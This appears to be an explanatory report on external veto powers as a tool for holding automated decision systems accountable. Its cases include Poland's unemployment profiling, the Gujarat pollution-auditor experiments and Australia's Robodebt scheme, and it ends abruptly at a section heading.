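# External veto power over decision-makers as a mechanism of algorithmic accountability

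## What an external veto is

An external veto is the power of an outside body to block, suspend or reverse an organisation's decision, whether or not the organisation agrees. Courts have this power over government departments, drug regulators over drug companies, and some city councils over city departments that want to use surveillance equipment. The idea has drawn new interest because governments and companies now leave many decisions about benefits, policing, credit and hiring partly or wholly to software, and many of the people who check that software can only report or advise.

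An auditor and a court both examined the software that Poland's job centres used to sort unemployed people, but of the two, only the court could end its use. From 2014 the software sorted people into three groups using a score based on 24 items of data, as Jedrzej Niklas describes in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The group determined what help a person could apply for. Around 30 percent of people were placed in the third group, which included many with disabilities, chronic illness or addiction, and the job centres had little to offer them. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be placed there. The Supreme Audit Office, which checks public spending, concluded that the scoring was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The auditors could publish that finding and recommend changes, but they could not stop the scoring.

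The Constitutional Tribunal did have that power. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, an ombudsman, brought the case, and on 6 June 2018 five judges unanimously struck down the clause that let the labour minister set the scheme's rules by regulation. Under the judgment, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the clause would lose force twelve months after publication. The government then proposed to repeal the whole scheme. In its memorandum on the bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the government wrote that the judgment made change necessary because job centres could not in practice assign anyone to a group without the regulation.

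The court deserves only part of the credit for ending the scoring. The same memorandum also cites the auditors and other critics, as well as a 2016 survey of 327 job centres in which 44.6 percent said the scoring did not help them direct assistance better and 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed. The judgment was also narrow. The judges objected that the rules were in a ministerial regulation rather than a statute, and they upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a person's grouping. On that reasoning, parliament could probably have written the scoring into a statute and kept it. Still, the scoring continued for years after the job centres complained, and it had an end date after the judgment.

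### Accountability and its consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

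Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thought that without the possibility of some sanction, an actor is only handing over information. But he chose the softer word "consequences" because "sanctions" would have excluded ombudsmen, who often get results without any formal power to punish. His examples include fines, disciplinary measures and bad publicity, as well as veto powers, which let a forum block or amend the actor's decisions.

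So an external veto is one consequence among several, and much real accountability happens without one. Bovens noted that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They depend on a parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency. The Polish ombudsman was in a similar position, but he could take his complaint to a court.

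Algorithmic accountability is this relationship applied to automated decisions. The actor is the organisation that builds or uses the system, since software cannot owe anyone an explanation. Its conduct includes the choice to automate, the design of the system, and what the system does to a particular person. Bovens's definition fits some vetoes awkwardly, because he described accountability as answering for things already done, and these vetoes apply before anything has happened. He did allow that the line between answering for past conduct and for planned conduct is thin in practice, and that accountability is partly about prevention. An agency that needs permission to use a new system must explain its plans to a forum that can refuse, which meets his definition except that the agency has not yet acted.

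### Audits, explanations, appeals and operators

In this report, a veto body is the court, regulator, board or trust that holds an external veto. The decision-maker is the organisation or automated system whose decision the veto body checks. Advisory oversight is review that can investigate, report or recommend but cannot stop a decision.

An audit, even by an outsider, is advisory oversight unless a law gives its findings some effect. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy rules in EU institutions, cites the episode as an example of symbolic oversight because the group had no power to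 change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

A right to an explanation gives information to the person affected, who must then find somebody able to act on it. Polish law gave unemployed people no such right. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had to go to court before it could publish the interview questions and scoring rules. AlgorithmWatch reported that publication helped people understand their results and helped a few game the interview. It did not oblige the ministry to change anything.

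An appeal inside the organisation and a human operator who may override the software come closer to a veto, since either can change an outcome. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for a person to oversee government software's decisions. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, on the model of the EU's data protection law. Fourteen stress that staff or judges have discretion to depart from the software's advice. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

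Green argued that none of this works well. An agency can avoid a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having a person click through the results at the end. Twelve of the laws also let people request human review of a fully automated decision, but that puts the burden on someone the decision has already hurt, who may not know the right exists.

Discretion has a worse record than one might expect. Police in London, watching a live facial recognition system, judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges make the opposite mistake and often depart from the scores that predict a defendant's risk, frequently to detain people whom the tool would have released. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations and training may not make oversight "meaningful" either. Explanations of an algorithm's output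 can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong, and training does not get rid of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

Green also complains that when an operator is formally in charge, the people who bought the system can blame the operator if it goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators and said the technology had not failed. Green pointed out that the same chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

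The evidence on human oversight is mixed. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their screening tool's errors, and making people commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's can help. Green's evidence also isn't enough to justify an external veto. Most of his studies are about people judging individual outputs badly, and an outsider shown the same outputs would presumably do no better.

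An outsider can have different incentives from an insider. The EDPS described field experiments that the European Commission's research service ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, some from software that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. Something similar seems to have happened in the Polish job centres, where clerks formally had the final say but overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and partly because they feared trouble with their supervisors. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them. A safety team with authority to halt a release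 inside an AI company could have the same weakness if the company can overrule or replace the team.

An outside body can also ask whether the organisation should be using the system at all, which a clerk with a queue of people waiting cannot. Green proposed a version of this, in which an agency would first have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight of it works, and could not use it until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. His model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval before using it. The council is part of the same city government, so it is external only to the department seeking approval, but the department cannot overrule it.

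### How vetoes differ

The Cambridge ordinance and the Polish judgment are both external vetoes but have little else in common. Six choices account for most of the variation among external vetoes.

1. The veto can come before or after the fact. Under an approval requirement, as in Cambridge, nothing may proceed until the veto body says yes. A stop order applies to something already running, which continues unless the veto body says no. By that time the system may have harmed people, and the organisation will have staff and contracts that depend on it.

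2. It can cover one decision or the whole system. A tribunal that restores one person's benefit leaves the software free to repeat the mistake on the next person. The Polish judges removed the legal basis for everyone's score at once.

3. Silence can mean yes or no. It normally blocks under an approval requirement and permits under a stop order, but a legislature can reverse this, for example by treating an application as approved if the regulator has not answered within 90 days. The rule decides which side gains when the veto body is slow or short of staff.

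4. The grounds can be narrow or wide, and either side may have to supply the evidence. One veto body may act only on a breach of law, while another may weigh safety or the public interest. If the decision-maker has to prove that its system is safe, the veto body will make more false rejections, which means blocking things that were safe. If the veto body has to prove harm, it will make more false approvals and let harmful things through.

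5. A block can last for days while someone investigates, or until the organisation fixes a fault, or for good. It can also start late. The Polish judgment left the scoring lawful for another twelve months.

6. Someone can usually appeal against a veto or overrule it. A court may quash a regulator's order, and a legislature may change the law that the court applied. It matters a lot who this is and how openly they have to do it. An override that needs a vote in parliament is harder to get than one that a minister can sign in private.

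### Insulation

A veto is of little use if the decision-maker can pressure whoever holds it. Insulation means the rules on appointment, dismissal, pay and information that keep the decision-maker's incentives from influencing the veto body.

The first question is how the members of the vetoing body are appointed, and the Polish court that ended the scoring system is a cautionary case. *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports the December 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the Polish court was not an independent and impartial tribunal, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. The case arose from two other judgments, about the primacy of EU law, and did not concern the ruling on job centres.

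In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons argued for a body separate from the executive that could halt a government's AI system or restrict its use. He took the idea from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, whose constitutional plan had a separate branch of government for auditing and impeaching officials. For countries that won't rewrite their constitutions, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggested an agency whose board the legislature appoints and whose members nobody can remove without good cause, since dismissal could otherwise undo a careful appointment.

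In the United States, that last protection has become much harder to provide. In March 2025 the President removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, saying only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In the lawsuit that followed, the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that Congress could not limit the President to removing the commissioners for cause, overruling a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve kept its independence, according to the Paul, Weiss memo *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Some room therefore remains for independent agencies, but an American veto body for AI could not simply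 copy the old commission model.

Funding puts subtler pressure on a regulator. A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it checks has a reason to keep them content, and one that depends on an annual government grant has a reason not to embarrass ministers. A long-term budget or a compulsory levy that no single company can withhold weakens both pressures.

A veto body can be honest, secure and well paid and still see only what the decision-maker chooses to show it. According to the EDPS, when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm, it met non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. A veto body in that position would have to rely on the decision-maker's own description of the system. The remedy is a legal right to inspect data and code and question staff without the decision-maker's permission.

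### Roman tribunes and Madison's doubts

The external veto is much older than computers. *Veto* is Latin for "I forbid", and in republican Rome a tribune of the plebs could forbid a magistrate's act but could not command in the magistrate's place. The common people elected the tribunes, by tradition from 494 BC. Anyone who harmed a tribune was accursed, but this religious protection did not prevent a tribune from being removed from office. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius blocked a land reform that his colleague Tiberius Gracchus had proposed. Gracchus had the assembly vote Octavius out of office and then passed the reform.

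James Madison worked on the same problem in Federalist 51, one of the essays he and others wrote in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have the means and the personal motives to resist the others, and as little say as possible over the others' appointments and pay. He was less confident about an absolute veto, because he feared that its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

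The two standard modern objections are close to his worries. One is capture, when a veto body serves the interests of those it checks, or of some other party, instead of the public's. The other is delay, because while the veto body decides, people go without something useful or, if the system is already running, keep living with something harmful.

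## Why advice may not be enough, and who should pay the checker

A developer can have good reasons to deploy a system that society would be better off without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying an AI system is worth $30 million to society, of which the developer gets $10 million and users and everyone else get $20 million. If the system fails, the developer loses $10 million in repairs, compensation and lost business, and other people lose $90 million.

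Let p be the chance that the system fails. Society's expected gain from deploying it is 30 − 100p, which is positive when p is below 0.3. The developer's expected gain is 10 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 1, so a developer that cares only about its own return will deploy any system that isn't certain to fail.

Suppose an auditor examines a system and correctly reports that p is 0.8. Society would expect to lose 50 if the system were deployed, but the developer would still expect to gain 2. The report doesn't change the developer's decision, because that decision wasn't based on a mistake. Advice may therefore not be enough even when everyone is honest and well informed.

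The argument is weakened, though, by how little the developer gains from releasing the system, which is only 2. If the auditor publishes the report and the developer loses more than 2 from the bad publicity, it will hold the system back without being forced to. Advice is therefore weakest where bad publicity hurts the decision-maker least, perhaps because the people harmed aren't its customers or have nowhere else to go. Unemployed people in Poland, for example, couldn't switch to another labour ministry.

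### What a veto is worth

Suppose 80 percent of the systems developers propose have p = 0.05 and the other 20 percent have p = 0.8. On average, a safer system is worth 25 to society and a dangerous one loses 50. Without a veto, developers deploy them all, and the average value per proposed system is 10 (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50). A veto body that blocks every dangerous system and nothing else raises that average to 20.

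Delay and mistakes both reduce that gain of 10. If society loses 1 for each month a system is under review, a ten-month review uses up the whole gain. If only 5 percent of systems were dangerous, the gain would be 2.5, and a review of two and a half months would use it up. The monthly loss here is made up, but economists have tried to measure the real loss from delaying new drugs.

A veto body that misjudges a third of the safe systems and a third of the dangerous ones does no better than having no veto. Each false approval does more damage than a false rejection (50 against 25), but there are four times as many safe systems as dangerous ones, so false rejections do twice as much damage in total.

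A veto body may also be partly captured. If it gives weight c to the developer's payoff and 1 − c to society's, it will block any system for which p is above (30 − 20c)/(100 − 90c).

| Weight on the developer's payoff (c) | Blocks systems with p above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The threshold moves slowly at first. With c at 0.8, the veto body lets through a system with p = 0.4, which on average loses society 10, but it still stops systems with p = 0.8 and would do so until c reached about 0.96. A partly captured veto body therefore passes marginal cases but still stops flagrant ones, so it could be well worth having. This protection is weaker if the developer supplies the estimate of p, since a developer that knows the threshold is 0.5 has every reason to report a p of 0.8 as 0.45.

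The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows p nearly this precisely for a new kind of AI system, and people who disagree about p will disagree about whether a block was a mistake. Adding up gains and losses across society also ignores who gets them, so a system that helps many people slightly and ruins a few can still show a net gain. The example assumes that developers are entirely selfish, which real ones often aren't, and that they can't withdraw a system at the first sign of trouble. In practice, an early enough stop order could prevent much of the damage.

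The list of proposed systems is also fixed in the example. A developer that expects a refusal might make its system safer, in which case the veto does more good than calculated. It might also work on making the system look safer.

### Why not rely on lawsuits

Courts could close the gap between the developer's interests and everyone else's by making the developer pay for the harm it does. In the example, a developer that bore about 33 of the cost of a failure would deploy exactly when p was below 0.3, with no veto body and no queue. (Making it pay the full 100 would be too much. It would then refuse to deploy anything with p above 0.1, because most of the benefits go to other people.)

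In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation to determine when each works better. He considered four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to administer.

Two considerations tend to favour lawsuits over an AI regulator. The developer usually knows its own system better than any official, and liability lets it act on that knowledge. Courts also get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator that requires approval has to examine every system, including the 80 percent that are fine.

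The other two points favour regulation. A company with assets of 12 cannot lose more than 12, whatever a court orders, so it would still expect a small gain from deploying the system with p = 0.8. Many victims also never sue. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may not know that software was involved, and if a million people each suffer a small harm, suing may not be worth the legal fees for any of them. The developer in the example, who bears 10 of the 100, could be legally liable for all of it but have only a one in ten chance of paying.

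Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that the law should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that neither approach alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better. These findings support some regulation of dangerous systems, but they don't specifically support vetoes, because a safety standard backed by fines is also regulation.

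### How a veto works before anyone uses it

Developers can anticipate a veto and adjust what they propose. Economists and political scientists have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in budgeting and legislation. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. The officials want to spend as much as possible. If voters reject the proposal, the budget reverts to a fallback already set by law.

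The voters' veto restrains the officials, but the officials keep a large advantage because they alone write the proposal. They can ask for the most that a majority will accept over the fallback, even if that is far more than most voters would have chosen. The worse the fallback, the more they can get. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is more decrepit, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

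Romer and Rosenthal also reached the odd conclusion that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them. If all of the tax needs approval, rejecting the officials' proposal leaves schools with no budget at all, so voters will accept almost any proposal. Oregon offered a way to test this because its school districts could levy an amount based on their 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year, and needed a vote only to exceed it. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would end up spending more than similar districts with a high one, and they were still testing this when they published.

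A veto body for automated systems would have the same problem, because what it can reasonably refuse depends on what happens after a refusal. If an agency has already dismissed its caseworkers, the veto body must choose between a flawed system and no working system. Refusal would be more realistic if a rule required the agency to keep the old process running until the new system is approved.

Later researchers applied the idea to American presidents, who can veto bills that Congress passes. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews this work. In one of its examples, policies lie on a line from 0 to 100. The current policy is at 0, Congress wants 100, and the president wants 25. The president will sign anything up to 50, because 50 is no further from 25 than 0 is. If Congress knows this and lacks the votes to override a veto, it passes a bill at 50 and the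 president signs it.

The president has moved the policy from 100 to 50 without vetoing anything. As Cameron and McCarty pointed out, the number of vetoes is therefore no guide to how much power a veto gives. A regulator that has never refused an application might be neglecting its job, or it might be so strict that nobody sends it a bad one, and the way to find out is to look at how applications changed. But Congress, which wrote the bill, got all the benefit of the deal, because the president is no happier with 50 than he was with 0.

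Vetoes happen in these models when Congress misjudges the president. Suppose he might instead be a moderate who wants 60 and would sign a bill at 100. If Congress thinks the stricter president is less than 50% likely, it does better on average by asking for 100, though it will sometimes get a veto.

A president can exploit that uncertainty. In *Veto bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron studied how presidents facing a Congress controlled by the other party used threats and vetoes to win concessions. A president may even veto a bill he prefers to the current policy, because a reputation for strictness will get him a better bill next time. Regulators can presumably do the same, but only if they keep their jobs long enough to build that reputation, which is another reason to protect them from dismissal.

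The proposer can also come back with another proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) found that a proposer who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to what has already passed, gets her favourite outcome wherever she starts. The result is about legislative votes, so it seems more relevant to a veto body that decides by majority than to a single official. A company might get further by asking a board to approve a series of small upgrades than by making one large request.

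In most of these models, though, the uncertainty is about what the veto holder wants. With an AI system, the uncertainty is more often about what the system does, so it matters a great deal whether someone independent can check the developer's account.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep such a checker honest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

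In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this. They randomly picked about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system and left the rest on the old one. For two years, each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers had randomly assigned to it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

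Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports on particles in the air were especially unreliable. They put 93 percent of plants within the limit, with most readings just below it, but the repeat measurements found 59 percent of plants above it.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and those firms reported more honestly where the pool paid them. So the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up.

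Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues gave reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

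The auditors had no veto and could only report. The regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it used this power quite often. In the year before the study, about 10 percent of the plants had lost their utilities at least once. Plants at more than ten times the pollution limit got one of the harshest penalties, a closure warning or a disconnection, over 70 percent of the time, while plants just above the limit rarely did. This probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

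Both groups of plants faced the same regulator with the same powers, so the experiment tested the effect of insulating auditors, not the effect of vetoes. It doesn't show whether auditors with their own veto would have done better. It also doesn't show that honest reports would have reduced pollution without a regulator able to act on them, and the worked example gives a reason to doubt that. But it is evidence against the idea that every checker needs a veto, because honest advice to a regulator that could issue stop orders was enough to change what the worst polluters did.

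Duflo and colleagues introduced nearly every part of the new system together, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They doubted that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost 1,300 dollars per plant and brought benefits of 7,300 dollars. A similar pool could pay the outsiders who evaluate AI models, but the trial lasted only two years, and the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

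The regulator was also unusually cooperative. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, it approved the changes being studied and was part of the study team. A regulator closer to the factories might never have agreed to the experiment.

A second experiment by the same researchers, on the regulator's own inspectors, suggests that insulation can be taken too far. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, which could limit favouritism. Compliance rose only slightly.

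Random visits were less likely than those the regulator chose to find extreme polluters, the only plants it was inclined to punish severely. When it could choose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the data, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants were polluting.

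So random selection worked well for assigning auditors to plants but poorly for choosing which plants to inspect. A veto body for AI probably needs similar freedom to concentrate on the systems it considers risky. But a captured regulator could use that freedom to avoid inspecting companies it favors.

### Vetoes held by the people at risk

Good pay and protection from dismissal don't settle who should hold a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for vetoes over military uses of AI research, held at least in part by the communities most exposed to those uses, such as minorities under heavy surveillance and people in regions where armies use autonomous weapons.

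Some proponents of a veto argue that AI researchers produce plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody has both the duty and the power to stop a harmful transfer. Responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices. A university that turns down military money falls behind one that accepts it, and the paperwork lets everyone feel they have dealt with the problem. These proponents suggest a committee that could block a transfer or deployment when it meets criteria set in advance, such as use in weapons without meaningful human control.

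There are good reasons to include the people at risk. They know how such systems work in practice, including details the developer's description may omit, and they bear costs that the developer doesn't. But their incentives also differ from society's. Suppose, in the worked example, that one community gets 5 of the benefit of 30 and bears 60 of the cost of a failure. It would want to block any system with p above about 0.08, including many that are worth having overall. A veto body that served only that community would also be captured, although the community would have a much better justification for its influence. Some people would accept those false rejections for military systems, but that position needs its own argument.

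The committee that Sahoo and colleagues sketch for a university has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. A veto takes five of the eight votes, so the community representatives could not block anything without persuading three other members. This gives the communities less power than Sahoo and colleagues call for elsewhere, where they write that affected communities should control such bodies and that inclusion alone is not enough.

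The sample rules also don't specify who appoints or pays the members. If the university does, the committee will be judging deals that bring money to its own employer, much as Gujarat's auditors judged the factories that hired them. The scope of the veto is also unclear. Sahoo and colleagues insist that vetoes should cover transfer and deployment but not publication, yet their model grant condition requires a committee to review some research before publication.

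Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a small mathematical model, which can't show that vetoes work because it is built on the assumption that they do. Without a veto, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce shrinks as more organisations get involved, falling to about 13 percent with six organisations and the default settings. With a veto, they set that share to 100 percent. They also choose how much restraint the veto produces. On the default settings, complete ethics paperwork without a veto prevents only about 2 percent of the harm. A veto with full restraint prevents all of it, but that figure is just what they put in. Restraint would have to be set lower for a veto body that was captured, slow or easy to evade, and the model provides no way to work out how much lower.

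Their historical examples are more useful, though mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can only refer violations to the UN Security Council, not impose sanctions, so its position is somewhat like that of the auditors in Gujarat. Export licensing is a real approval requirement, as is review by ethics boards in American medical research, where a study on people cannot begin until a board agrees. Sahoo and colleagues credit those boards with preventing abuses like the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. That is plausible, but they compare research before and after the boards existed without separating the boards' effect from other changes.

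They offer even less evidence in answering the usual objections. On capture, they argue that some risk of abuse is better than the certainty of unchecked militarisation, which ignores every option in between. On delay, they expect a review to take 30 to 60 days. In the worked example, that would reduce a gain of 10 by only 1 or 2, so the review would be well worth the delay, but they give no data on how long such reviews really take. They do ask researchers to collect records of actual veto decisions and track what happened afterwards.

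## Tribunals and courts against automated welfare systems

From at least March 2017, members of an Australian tribunal were cancelling welfare debts because the government's method of calculating them could not prove that anyone owed money. The government kept using this method until November 2019.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the tribunal could cancel any debt that somebody brought before it, but it couldn't order the department to stop raising new ones. A Dutch court did have power over a whole system, and in 2020 it used that power against SyRI, a tool for finding benefit and tax fraud.

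### How averaging created debts

Much of what the public knows about Robodebt comes from a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, recipients had to explain the difference online. If they didn't respond, or only confirmed the annual figure, the software recalculated their benefit as if they had earned that pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. But by law, the benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

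Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above $150 a fortnight. Someone works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight.

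| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $75 |

She now appears to have received $425 too much in each of the last 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total. With the department's 10 percent penalty, the bill comes to $6,077.50, although she owes nothing. If the employer had given the exact dates she worked, the software would have kept her wages in the first half of the year and found no debt.

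Averaging can also miss real overpayments. A person on the full benefit who earns $300 every second fortnight and doesn't declare it is overpaid $75 each time, but the average of $150 a fortnight is too low to reduce the benefit. The method is safe only for people with steady earnings. As an expert who reported to the Royal Commission explained in Austaxpolicy, this rules out many people who don't work standard hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

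The department had reason to know this before it started. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary. Ministers expected the package containing the proposal to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

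Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatched files a year, contacting recipients and employers before raising a debt. After the full launch in September 2016, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove debts going back five years or more, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

### Why the tribunal's rulings changed so little

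Anyone with a Robodebt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the tribunal, gave the first of his five rulings against the averaging method used to calculate these debts on 8 March 2017. The Royal Commission counted 424 tribunal cases about averaging, according to the minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Even if recipients had won all of them, that would be about one win for every 900 people who eventually received refunds.

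A ruling at the tribunal's first tier settled only the case before it. In other cases, the law required only that the head of Social Services apply policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case, usually by looking for better evidence of the person's income, but otherwise ignored the reasoning.

It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* pointed out. The rulings didn't circulate widely even inside the department. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Nobody could have read all of the roughly 13,000 tribunal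 decisions made each year, but a ruling that the department's main debt programme had no legal foundation should have reached the person in charge of reviews.

The department's failure to appeal is harder to excuse. Under an agreement between the two departments, Human Services had to refer cases to Social Services if they involved a significant legal error or were likely to attract media attention. Social Services could then consider an appeal. The Commission found that these rulings met the test for referral, since Human Services disagreed with them. Carney told the Commission that the department "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, but The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unenforceable.

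The Commission concluded that the lack of appeals shielded Social Services from bad publicity. It also suited the department financially. Losing an occasional case cost it one debt, while losing an appeal could have cost it the scheme. A department in that position will give way to the few people who complain and keep collecting from the rest, and a veto over single decisions can't prevent this. (Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on single posts, faces a related difficulty.)

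The tribunal was also poorly protected from government pressure. Carney reapplied for his position in 2017, the year of his rulings, and the government did not reappoint him, which he said surprised him. This doesn't prove retaliation, but members who need the government to renew their terms have a reason to be cautious about ruling against it.

### An ombudsman who relied on the department

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt on his own initiative in early 2017. He could request documents, publish findings and recommend changes, but he couldn't suspend the scheme. He did rightly ask whether averaging was legal.

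Social Services first gave him new in-house advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the data. That was untrue, because the original proposal had already included this step. The head of Social Services also wrote to assure him that the system was lawful.

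The Ombudsman still had doubts about whether Robodebt was legal, but he left the question out of his April 2017 report. After a good deal of input from Human Services staff, he reported technical problems with the system but was satisfied that it calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials used the report for years as proof that Robodebt was legal. The Ombudsman raised the question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report too.

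Advisory oversight did some harm in the Robodebt case, because the government could use the Ombudsman's mistaken report to defend the scheme. A power to stop the scheme wouldn't have helped, because the Ombudsman believed what officials told him. He might have learned more by referring the legal question to a tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended preserving the Ombudsman's powers to refer matters to whatever tribunal replaced the existing one.

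### The Federal Court cases

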